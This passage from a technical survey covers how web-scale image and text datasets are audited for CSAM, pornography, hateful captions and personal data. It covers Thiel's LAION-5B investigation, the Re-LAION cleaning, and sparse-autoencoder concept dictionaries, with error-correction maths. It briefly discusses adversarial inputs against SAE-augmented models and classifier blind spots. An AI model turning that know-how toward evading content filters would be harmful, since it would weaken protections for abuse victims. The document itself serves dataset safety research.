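Joseph and colleagues' results show why the independence of two defences has to be measured. SAE suppression changes the image encoder and Defense-Prefix changes the input to the text encoder, but they seem to fail on many of the same pictures. On the Materzyńska collection, their error rates were 21% and 17%. Combining them gave an error rate of 12%, compared with about 4% if the failures were independent and either defence working were enough. On the other two collections, the combination did no better than the better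 of the two defences. The 4% estimate is only a rough comparison, because the combination is a single classifier with both changes, and some of the errors probably have nothing to do with the text in the pictures.

Some evidence suggests that adding an SAE to a model changes which inputs cause failures. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that inserting an SAE into a language model made harmful inputs designed for the original model less effective, especially when the SAE allowed few active features. But those inputs were designed without accounting for the SAE, so someone who knew about it might create more effective ones.

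A nudity feature and a trained head on the same CLIP embedding probably share many errors, so the feature should add more to hash matching or to a classifier with its own image encoder, such as NudeNet, than to that head. To measure this, a service would need to run the feature and the other filter on the same altered images and count how many get past both.

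## Audits of web-scale image collections with hashes, classifiers and similarity search

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the best-known audit of a web-scale image collection, a search for CSAM in LAION-5B, parts of which developers used to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel combined hash matching, classifiers and a comparison of embeddings because each method would have missed much of the material on its own. Comparing embeddings helped him find candidates that were on no hash list, so his audit is also the nearest precedent for one that uses dictionary features.

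LAION-5B lists the web addresses of about 5.85 billion pictures. The nonprofit LAION compiled the list, added each picture's caption and a score for how likely the picture is to be unsafe for work, and computed CLIP embeddings. The pictures themselves remain on the original websites, and anyone training a model on them has to download them.

### How Thiel's investigation worked

Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, interviewed Thiel about his method. His team at the Stanford Internet Observatory sent web addresses to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched each picture and compared its perceptual hash with those of known CSAM. The researchers never had to download or view the pictures, which would have been illegal. The service handled only about five pictures a second, so checking the whole collection would have taken 37 years. The team therefore started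 with pictures that LAION's own classifier had scored as likely to be unsafe.

The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that may lawfully view such material, and its staff removed the false matches. The confirmed pictures then became the seeds for a similarity search for other pictures with embeddings close to a seed's. Any false match left among the seeds would have led to more irrelevant results.

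The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which the team checked for known CSAM with PhotoDNA. A classifier from Thorn scored the images that PhotoDNA did not match, and the team sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P. Separately, the team compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION-5B's metadata with NCMEC's hashes of known CSAM.

According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the investigation found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 are unconfirmed but may still be harmful.

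Thiel called the total "inherently a significant undercount". Hash lists are incomplete, many pictures had gone offline, the team had no access to LAION's original copies, and classifiers miss some unsafe pictures. About 30% of the links the team checked were dead. If those had led to CSAM as often as the live ones, the true number would be about 43% higher, and higher still if abuse images disappear faster than other pictures, as Thiel expected. He guessed that the collection contained two to five times what he had found, which could mean 2,000 to 16,000 instances, depending on whether he was counting confirmed or suspected ones.

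### Similarity search as a forerunner of feature-based audits

If all embeddings have length one, a similarity search flags a picture with embedding $x$ when

$$s\cdot x > t$$

where $s$ is the seed's embedding and $t$ is a threshold. A single dictionary feature uses the same kind of rule, with a learned direction in place of $s$. An auditor can apply either to embeddings that already exist, without downloading any pictures. Both can even flag pictures that have since gone offline, though nobody may then be able to confirm what those pictures showed.

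The main difference is that similarity search takes its direction from the embedding of a seed image, while a feature's direction comes from the dictionary. The seed's embedding represents everything in the picture, including the room and the lighting, so some of its neighbours will share only the room. A good feature would respond to one kind of content in many settings. An auditor could use it without starting from a confirmed abuse image, but only if the dictionary happens to contain it, whereas any picture can be a seed.

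In Thiel's investigation, the similarity search only produced candidates, and other tools and human review were used to identify what the pictures were. These checks were necessary because nearly all the candidates were false leads. All the methods together found 3,226 suspected instances, so if there were at least 200,000 candidates, no more than 1.6% of them can have been suspected instances. The search was still useful because it narrowed the pool. Suspected instances made up about one in 1.8 million entries in the dataset, so if even one candidate in 1,000 was CSAM, it was about 1,800 times more concentrated among the candidates than in the whole dataset.

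*Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) divides the work similarly. It searches for pregnancy ultrasounds using the CLIP embeddings of LAION-400M, a smaller collection that LAION released in 2021. Other software then reads the text printed on the scans and extracts names, places, dates and phone numbers. The embeddings only have to distinguish ultrasounds from other pictures, which is much easier than identifying a patient.

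Similarity search is less convincing as proof that a collection is clean. *MONET* (2026) built a dataset for training image generators and removed pictures that any of three classifiers flagged as unsafe for work. It then used a small set of such pictures as seeds and inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of each in the remaining data, using DINOv2 embeddings. It found nothing harmful and took this as support for its filters. But even ten seeds would cover at most 1,000 of the 118.6 million pictures, all of them similar to the seeds, so the search provides little evidence about other kinds of harm.

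### How LAION repaired the collection

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023. On 30 August 2024, it released a revised version called Re-LAION-5B, which LAION (2024) describes as the first web-scale dataset of its kind to be thoroughly cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM. It had removed 2,236 links by comparing the collection with hashes from three sources:

| Source | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
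|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total without duplicates | – | 2,236 |

The lists from the two child-protection organisations, C3P and the IWF, account for at most 1,147 of these links, so at least 1,089, or nearly half, came only from Thiel's much shorter list. Some were probably resized or recompressed copies of known pictures, which PhotoDNA can match but an exact hash cannot. Others may have been new material found by the similarity search and Thorn's classifier. Matching against the 16 million hashes from C3P and the IWF would have left both kinds in the collection.

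LAION matched exact hashes of the pictures, which it had computed in early 2023, and hashes of some web addresses. This meant that nobody had to visit a suspected link, and that the check covered pictures that had since gone offline. Exact matching also avoided the many false matches that Amazon's looser threshold produced in 2025.

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. That is reasonable if it covers only files whose exact hashes were on the lists. LAION also says the number refutes claims that the collection had many thousands of such links. That doesn't follow, because matching against the lists would miss altered copies and pictures that nobody has reported. Even Thiel's count of suspected instances was higher than 2,236.

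In addition to using the lists, LAION removed about 65 million entries that had both a high unsafe score and suspicious words in the caption. A stricter version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 176 million entries, including most not-safe-for-work images. These removals probably caught some unlisted CSAM too, though nobody can say how much. They also mix the 2,236 links with millions of harmless ones, so comparing the old and new versions doesn't reveal which links were illegal.

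Changing the list cannot clean copies that people have already downloaded or models they have trained. Thiel told Hendrix that probably thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone.

The same problem affects tools for detecting sexual content. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) examined the dataset behind NudeNet, the nudity detector that many of the experiments on image generators used as a judge. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of its more than 700,000 pictures were known or suspected to be CSAM or other abusive material involving minors. That is about one in 1,000, far more than the one in 1.8 million suspected in LAION-5B, probably because the NudeNet dataset draws heavily on sexual pictures. This count is also likely to be low, because C3P searched only for material it already knew about.

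### Pornography and misogyny in LAION-400M

Auditors of lawful content can look at what they find and publish examples. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) examined LAION-400M soon after its release, using a public web page that searched its images by CLIP similarity. Many ordinary words associated with women, such as "Latina", returned pornography, and some of the results depicted rape.

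A search page returns the closest pictures even when few are good matches, so these results showed that the content was present but not how common it was. CLIP might also associate "Latina" with pornography more strongly than the captions do, so Birhane and colleagues checked by counting captions directly. Of 37,769 entries with "Latina" in the caption, 10,658 (28%) had at least one of seven sexual or suggestive terms in the caption or web address. LAION had labeled 38% of the pictures in those entries as unlikely to be unsafe for work.

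The 28% may be much too high. One of the seven terms was "hot", which a simple string search would also find in "photo" and "hotel". If the researchers did not restrict the search to whole words, they would have counted many innocent web addresses, some of which LAION's flag may have classified correctly. The searches are still good evidence that LAION-400M contained violent pornography, but the caption count is a poor estimate of how much.

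### Hateful captions

A later audit, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), used a more systematic sample to compare LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The researchers drew 100,000 captions from each file in the two collections, which gave 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. They scored every sampled caption with a text classifier for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and counted those with any score above 0.5.

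The share was 0.298% in the smaller collection (95% confidence interval 0.292% to 0.304%) and 0.344% in the larger one (0.341% to 0.347%). Birhane and colleagues conclude that hateful content increased with scale, but they acknowledge that the increase could be partly because LAION had also relaxed its rule for how well a caption must match its picture.

The narrow intervals account for sampling error but not the classifier's mistakes, which could matter far more. If the classifier catches 80% of hateful captions, the prevalence formula given earlier puts the true share in the larger collection at about 0.31% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but at about 0.06% with a rate of 0.3%. The classifier gave a political headline about taxes and illegal immigrants a score of 0.90 for hate, a label many people would dispute. The comparison between the collections is more reliable than either collection's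 percentage, provided the classifier makes similar mistakes on both.

The audit also shows that estimates based on one collection can be wrong for another. Extrapolating from the LAION-400M sample gave at most 7.1 million flagged captions in the larger collection, but a sample of the larger collection itself suggested 7.9 to 8.6 million.

Among pictures that LAION's image classifier rated safe, about 0.24% had captions that were probably hateful, and some of these described sexual violence against women. A dictionary feature applied only to image embeddings would miss these captions, as the classifier did, because neither uses the text. An auditor would have to apply a dictionary to the caption embeddings as well.

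### Personal data in CommonPool

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, relied on people to confirm what software had flagged. They studied DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion picture-caption pairs. Its developers had filtered out unsafe pictures and text and provided automatic face blurring, but wrote in *DataComp* (2023) that the collection was still "highly likely" to contain sensitive data.

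The researchers sampled a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million entries. To find résumés, they used software to read the text in each picture and searched it for relevant words. This produced 3,634 pictures they could download, of which 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. They looked up the people named and confirmed 168 by matching details on LinkedIn or elsewhere online. Scaling up from the confirmed cases gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such documents in CommonPool. The sample also contained passports, credit cards and children's birth certificates.

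Hong and colleagues tested CommonPool's face blurring with a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition. In 100,000 random pictures, Rekognition found faces in 1,445 where CommonPool's own detector had found none. People checked all of these and confirmed 854 real faces, while the rest were drawings or mistakes. Hong and colleagues therefore estimate that the blurring misses faces, most of them small, in 100 to 119 million CommonPool pictures. This is a minimum, because Rekognition misses faces too.

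A dictionary feature could replace Rekognition in an audit of a nudity or violence filter. It would not need to be very accurate, since people would check the pictures it flagged, but it would have to find pictures that the original filter missed.

Random sampling works for résumés and faces because they are fairly common. A 0.1% sample of LAION-5B would contain about three of Thiel's 3,226 suspected instances, and could contain none. To find content that rare, an auditor has to search where it is most likely to be, and so cannot estimate the dataset's total by simply scaling up the count.

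### What the designs miss and who can repeat them

| Audit | What it counts | What it misses | Who could repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM in LAION-5B | Suspected and confirmed instances | Dead links, and new images that the search and classifiers overlook | A group with access to restricted hash tools and a lawful verifier |
| Cleaning of Re-LAION-5B | Exact matches with listed files or addresses | Altered copies and unlisted images | An organisation that the list holders trust |
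| Hateful captions in LAION | Captions above a classifier's threshold | Hate in pictures, and captions the classifier misjudges | Anyone with the captions |
| Personal data in CommonPool | Items that people confirmed in a random sample | Dead links, and items the software does not flag | Anyone who can download the sample |

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels the people in pictures across the whole collection. Labelling everything removes sampling error but does not remove labelling mistakes. A dictionary that scored every embedding in a collection would also still make labelling mistakes.

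Links to some kinds of content fail more often than others. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the CommonPool sample no longer worked, though all of them had worked about two years earlier. Links with captions mentioning résumés failed much less often than average, while those with captions mentioning credit cards failed slightly more often. An auditor therefore cannot correct every estimate by the same percentage. Later audits of the same sample will also cover less of what the models trained on.

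Embeddings and exact hashes last longer than links, so developers could help auditors by saving both when they build a collection. Publishing them is riskier. Hong and colleagues point out that LAION's search tool let people look for their own pictures and ask for them to be removed, but could also help others gather personal information about those people. Developers could instead give access only to vetted auditors, but then no one else could check the results.

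## Audits with concept dictionaries

The audits of LAION and CommonPool each looked for categories chosen in advance, such as CSAM, hateful captions or personal data. With a concept dictionary, an auditor can start without a category by finding the features that activate most across a collection and reading through the list. Researchers have done this with small image datasets and with text, and have found patterns they weren't looking for. Nobody appears to have done it for harmful content in a web-scale image collection, so the evidence for this method comes almost entirely from ordinary subjects.

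### Describing a dataset in words

SpLiCE, whose dictionary consists of words and short phrases, gives the most readable summaries. Ideally it would describe each picture in as few words as possible. If $x$ is the picture's centred embedding, the columns of $C$ are the embeddings of the words, and $w$ holds their weights, the aim is

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\lVert w\rVert_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \cos(x, Cw)\ge 1-\epsilon$$

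where $\lVert w\rVert_0$ counts the words with a weight above zero and $\epsilon$ limits how far the description may stray from the embedding. Trying every combination of 15,000 words is impractical, so Bhalla and colleagues penalise the total weight instead of the number of words, which gives the solver described earlier. Their settings leave about 5 to 20 words per picture.

The vocabulary is drawn from the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the LAION-400M captions. It excludes near-duplicates, and phrases whose embeddings were almost the same as the average of their two words' embeddings.

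However, they filtered out not-safe-for-work samples before counting, which is probably why the list lacks the unsafe terms that Gentile and colleagues looked for. SpLiCE would have to describe a pornographic picture with the closest milder words, and an auditor would need to know in advance what to look for to add the missing ones.

SpLiCE summarises a dataset by describing each picture as a weighted set of concepts and combining the weights. For ImageNet's monarch butterflies, one of the main concepts was "lilac flowers", and the researchers confirmed by eye that nearly half of the monarch pictures in the validation set contained purple flowers.

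In their summary of CIFAR100, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts in the class "woman". For "man", the only clothing concepts in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then looked through the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

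SpLiCE revealed this sexualised content without any labelled examples of it. But those pictures made up at least 12% of the class, and the words for them are common enough in ordinary captions to pass the filter. The result doesn't show that SpLiCE would reveal something explicit in one picture out of 1,000.

SpLiCE also leaves out much of what an embedding contains. Its reconstructions were often no closer to the original embeddings in cosine similarity than those from a dictionary of random directions, although they worked far better for classification. Bhalla and colleagues think most of the missing information is unrelated to the picture's meaning. Some of it is related, though, because accuracy on ImageNet rose significantly when they added the names of its classes to the dictionary. Many of those classes are animal species that are hard to describe in one or two words.

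### Sorting concepts into target, context and bias

ConceptScope learns its dictionary from pictures. Choi and Lim trained an SAE on the patch activations of a CLIP model, using ImageNet, and designed the method for datasets whose pictures have class labels. For each class, it sorts the concepts into three types:

- Target concepts are essential for recognising the class, such as a sea turtle's shell.
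- Context concepts appear with the class but are not essential, such as water or sand.
- Bias concepts are context concepts that appear unusually strongly in the class. Beaches are one for ImageNet's leatherback turtles, because about 75% of those pictures show a beach and only 15% are underwater.

The sorting relies on CLIP's text matching. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the similarity between picture $x$ and the name of class $y$. ConceptScope uses the concept's heat map to blank out the part of the picture where concept $c$ is active, or to keep only that part. It then averages two ratios over the pictures in the class:

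$$N=\operatorname{mean}\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x\text{ without }c)},\qquad S=\operatorname{mean}\frac{P(y\mid \text{only }c)}{P(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose a turtle picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "sea turtle". The similarity is 0.24 without the shell and 0.27 for the shell alone, so $N$ is 1.25, $S$ is 0.90, and their average is about 1.08. For the beach, the same two similarities are 0.29 and 0.18, and the average is about 0.82. Concepts that score well above the class's mean become targets, and the rest become context. A context concept also counts as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts.

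Choi and Lim found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class in the datasets they explored. Mannequins often appeared with necklaces, for example, and many of the pictures labelled "bridegroom" had East Asian settings. Finding such concepts could help a developer check the training data for a nudity classifier. If "beach" were a bias concept for the nude pictures, the classifier might have learned to flag beaches.

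ConceptScope would probably miss rare harm because its last step averages each feature's activation over a class. If an injury feature has an activation of 5 on one picture in 10,000, and a beach feature has an activation of 2 on three quarters of the pictures, their averages are 0.0005 and 1.5, so ConceptScope would report the beaches and not the injuries.

Web collections have captions instead of class labels. An auditor could create classes, for instance by grouping pictures by website, and look for concepts that are unusually strong in one class.

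### How accurate ConceptScope's concepts are

Choi and Lim tested how well single features detect labelled attributes in six datasets. For each attribute, they used training labels to choose the best feature and the threshold that gave the highest F1. They compared these features with detection from captions written by two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, using a language model to classify whether each caption implied the attribute. The table gives F1 scores.

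| Attributes | ConceptScope | LLaVA-NeXT captions | BLIP-2 captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Actions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The comparison gives ConceptScope an advantage because only ConceptScope had labels to learn from. A caption that mentions a "pattern" but not that it is dotted counts as a miss, even if the model that wrote it would have answered correctly when asked about dots. Comparing ConceptScope with a linear probe trained on the same labels would have been a harder test.

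None of the six datasets concerns harmful content. The action group is probably the closest to violence, and it is the only one where captions did slightly better.

Another experiment tested how well methods could find known misleading patterns in a dataset, such as a background that usually accompanies one class. Each method ranked pictures by how strongly they showed the pattern, and its score, called precision at 10, was the share of its top ten that actually showed it. On NICO++, ConceptScope scored between 72.9% and 74.0%, depending on how strong the pattern was in the training data. The best competing method, ViG-Bias, scored between 60.0% and 66.7%. Both scored 100% on two easier datasets.

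The rival methods look for patterns in a trained classifier's mistakes, whereas ConceptScope examines the dataset itself and can be used before anyone trains a model on it. This makes it a promising way to find possible problems to investigate. However, ten correct pictures don't show how many others the feature missed, so the result does not establish that ConceptScope can count the images containing a concept.

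### Comparing collections of text

The broadest set of tests is on text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran documents through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and recorded each SAE feature's maximum activation in each document. They used these values for four tasks:

| Task | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing datasets | Subtract the shares of documents that activate each feature | Larger confirmed differences than a language model found, at a half to an eighth of the cost |
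| Finding correlations | Look for features with unrelated labels that activate together | Found artificial correlations that a language model found only in some runs |
| Clustering | Group documents using only features relevant to a chosen property | Grouped maths answers by reasoning style, where ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject |
| Retrieval | Rank documents by the features that match a query | Generally matched or beat ordinary embeddings |

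The correlation method could be especially useful for audits, because it doesn't require either feature to be common. If two features activate on shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the documents, and together on a share $p_{ij}$, the score is

$$\text{NPMI}=\frac{\ln\big(p_{ij}/(p_i\,p_j)\big)}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

The score is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if they always appear together, even if that happens in only 1% of documents. To test the SAE method, Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the correlations, while the language model found them inconsistently when the researchers shuffled the texts.

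In 5,000 real internet comments, features for offensive language tended to appear with features for race, gender and religion. On images, the same co-occurrence score might show that a feature for violence often activates alongside a feature for women. Birhane and colleagues had to search for particular words to find this pattern in LAION-400M.

The toolkit also found a flaw in the data used to train Tulu 3, a language model. Maths features in the prompts were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the responses, because many of the responses included "I hope it is correct". The researchers then tested Tulu 3 and found that it had learned to write this phrase, sometimes even in answers to coding questions. The language model they used for comparison missed the correlation.

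SAE features also had an advantage in retrieval. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetition, while SAE features returned a text that repeated itself. Moderators similarly need to separate threats from news reports about threats.

But the dictionary in these tests would be a poor choice for a safety audit. Goodfire, the company that released it, had removed "a significant portion of harmful features". Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be why they found labels for only 61,521 of its 65,536 features. An auditor who didn't know about the removal could conclude that a collection has no harmful content when the dictionary only lacks the features to detect it.

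The SAE method's advantage over language models is also less clear than it first seemed. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared it with an improved baseline in which a language model describes how two models' responses to each prompt differ and a program groups similar descriptions. The two approaches did about equally well overall, but the baseline gave broader descriptions. For instance, it found that a model used more tables, while the SAE method found that the model used more of the characters that make up tables.

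Both methods detected that one model gave harmful financial advice, even though it did so in only 3.4% of the test cases. Neither detected that another model had learned to assume its users were female, because the assumption never appeared explicitly in the responses to the 1,000 prompts. Kempf and colleagues conclude that neither method has been tested enough to serve as an audit on its own.

### Comparing generated pictures with real ones

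A dictionary can also show which concepts an image generator draws too rarely or too often. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, took 10,000 pictures and captions from LAION-5B and had four generators draw a new picture from each caption. They compared the activations of 32,000 features on the real and generated pictures. The SAE was trained on DINOv2, which has no text encoder, so an auditor could not search the SAE's features by embedding a word.

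For each feature, the researchers subtracted its average activation on real pictures, $\bar z_k$, from its average on generated ones, $\bar z'_k$, and converted the difference to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\delta_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\bar z'_k-\bar z_k)}}$$

A score of 0.5 means no difference. Features scoring below 0.1 counted as suppressed, and those above 0.9 as exaggerated. The generators drew too few bird feeders, DVDs and blank areas on documents, and too many palm trees and wooden backgrounds. The scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were strongly correlated (0.82), but version 1.5's correlations with the other two generators, PixArt and Kandinsky, were below 0.5.

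A developer could use the same comparison to check whether a generator still draws violence after someone has filtered its training data. The score is badly suited to rare content, though. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 1% of the real pictures, and the generator never draws what it represents. The averages are 0.1 and 0, so the formula gives 0.475, which looks like almost no difference. (Bohacek and colleagues do report larger errors for rare concepts, so their activations may be on a larger scale than in this example.)

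The sample is also small for this purpose, as the researchers acknowledge. A random sample of 10,000 pictures has about a 37% chance of missing something that appears in one picture out of 10,000.

### Correcting a count for the detector's errors

When an auditor counts the pictures that exceed a suitable feature's threshold, the count includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. The prevalence formula given earlier, $\pi=(q-f)/(r-f)$, corrects for both. It comes from writing the flagged share as true flags plus false ones, $q=r\pi+f(1-\pi)$, and solving for the true share $\pi$.

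If a feature flags 2% of a collection, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 70%, the estimated true share is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01), or 1.45%. A collection of a billion pictures would then contain about 14.5 million true cases. The feature would flag about 10.1 million of them, along with 9.9 million harmless pictures, and miss 4.3 million.

The estimate is only as good as the two error rates:

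| False-positive rate | Recall | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 70% | 1.45% |
| 0.9% | 70% | 1.59% |
| 1.1% | 70% | 1.31% |
| 1.0% | 60% | 1.69% |
| 1.0% | 80% | 1.27% |
| 2.0% | 70% | 0% |

In the last row, false alarms alone would account for every flag. These rates must also apply to the collection being audited, and rates measured on photographs may not hold for drawings.

Three classifiers removed 1.19 million pictures from the dataset behind *MONET*, about 1% of those they checked. The share that was truly unsafe depends heavily on the classifiers' error rates. If their combined recall was 90% and their false-positive rate 0.1%, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe. With the same recall and a false-positive rate of 0.9%, only about 0.11% were. Removing a picture when any one classifier flags it makes a higher false-positive rate more likely. This was a reasonable way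 to get cleaner data, but it makes the number removed a poor estimate of how many pictures were unsafe.

The correction fails for very rare content, as in the earlier example of a billion images. If one picture in a million is a true case, an auditor using the feature in the first example would have to know its false-positive rate to within about 0.00003 percentage points to estimate the number of true cases to within 50%. Measuring the rate that precisely, with 95% confidence, would take roughly 320 billion harmless test pictures, more than 50 times as many as LAION-5B lists.

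Low recall makes the problem worse, and a feature may have low recall if the dictionary splits a harm among several features. If a feature catches only 5% of injuries and has a 1% false-positive rate, the denominator is 0.04 instead of 0.69. Misjudging the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points would then shift the estimate by 2.5 percentage points.

Comparing two collections is easier. If a feature has the same error rates on both, the false alarms cancel out:

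$$\pi_1-\pi_2=\frac{q_1-q_2}{r-f}$$

If a feature has 70% recall and the same false-positive rate in two collections, flagging 2.5% of one and 2.0% of the other suggests a true difference of about 0.7 percentage points. But the false-positive rates may differ. For example, an injury feature will probably raise more false alarms in a collection with many more medical pictures.

For content that is not too rare, auditors can avoid these assumptions by reviewing random samples of both flagged and unflagged pictures. In the first example, a sample of 1,000 flagged pictures should contain about 507 true cases, and a sample of 2,000 unflagged pictures should contain about nine. Together, the samples again give an estimate of 1.45%, with a plausible range of roughly 1.2% to 1.9%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the nine true cases in the unflagged sample, so auditors need to review unflagged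 pictures too.

### Finding the unexpected and measuring the known

Poor recall matters much less when the aim is discovery. A feature that activates on only a tenth of the injuries in a collection would badly undercount them, but it could still alert an auditor that they are there. *Position* points out that people can then label the data for that concept directly and stop using the activations. If the feature turns out to mean something else, the labelling will reveal it.

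The paper cites Movva and colleagues (2025), who used SAE features to study which chatbot responses people preferred. They found that people often preferred toxic responses. Someone checking only for expected preferences, such as politeness or length, could have missed this.

A missed harm is harder to notice than an inaccurate count, because the auditor sees nothing wrong. The dictionary may have no feature for the harm, or the feature may rank too low for anyone to examine it. When comparing models, Jiang and colleagues wrote new labels for the 200 features that differed most, out of more than 60,000. Tests of discovery should therefore measure how often a method finds things that researchers know are present, as the tests with artificial correlations did.

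Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, show how to move from a dictionary to a filter for a large collection. They wanted to remove medical text from a language model's training data, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their method had three main steps:

1. A language model read descriptions of an SAE's features and picked out the medical ones. After discarding unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600.
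2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one.
3. They trained a linear probe on a small language model to reproduce the labels, and used the probe to filter the training data.

The full collection was filtered with a probe instead of the SAE, because running the SAE on all of it would have been "prohibitively expensive" and because probes tend to be better classifiers. The probe's F1 on web documents was 0.894, but this measures agreement with the SAE's labels, so it doesn't show how often those labels were right. Better evidence that the filtering worked is that models trained on the filtered text scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in unrelated subjects barely changed.

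This seems to be the closest anyone has come to using dictionary features to screen a web-scale collection for unwanted content, though the collection was text and the subject was harmless. Bohacek and colleagues used images from LAION-5B, but only 10,000, and did not look for harmful content.

The amount of computation required doesn't explain the gap. Rathi and Radford's method needed a lot because its SAE used activations from a model with nine billion parameters. An auditor who already has CLIP embeddings needs to run only the SAE's encoder, which takes about 9.4 million multiplications per picture with 768 numbers per embedding and 12,288 features. A GPU doing 100 trillion multiplications a second could process LAION-5B in about ten minutes, although reading some nine terabytes of embeddings would take much longer. ConceptScope would take far more work because it uses patch activations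 from inside CLIP, so the auditor would have to download every picture and could not include those that have gone offline.

An easier first step would be to test discovery with lawful pictures. Researchers could add photographs of surgery to a million ordinary web pictures, so that surgery made up 1% of the collection, then 0.1%, then 0.01%. At each level, an auditor who didn't know what had been added would read the top 200 features and report anything surprising. The level at which surgery no longer appeared in the top 200 would give a rough idea of how common a harm must be for an auditor to find it with a dictionary.
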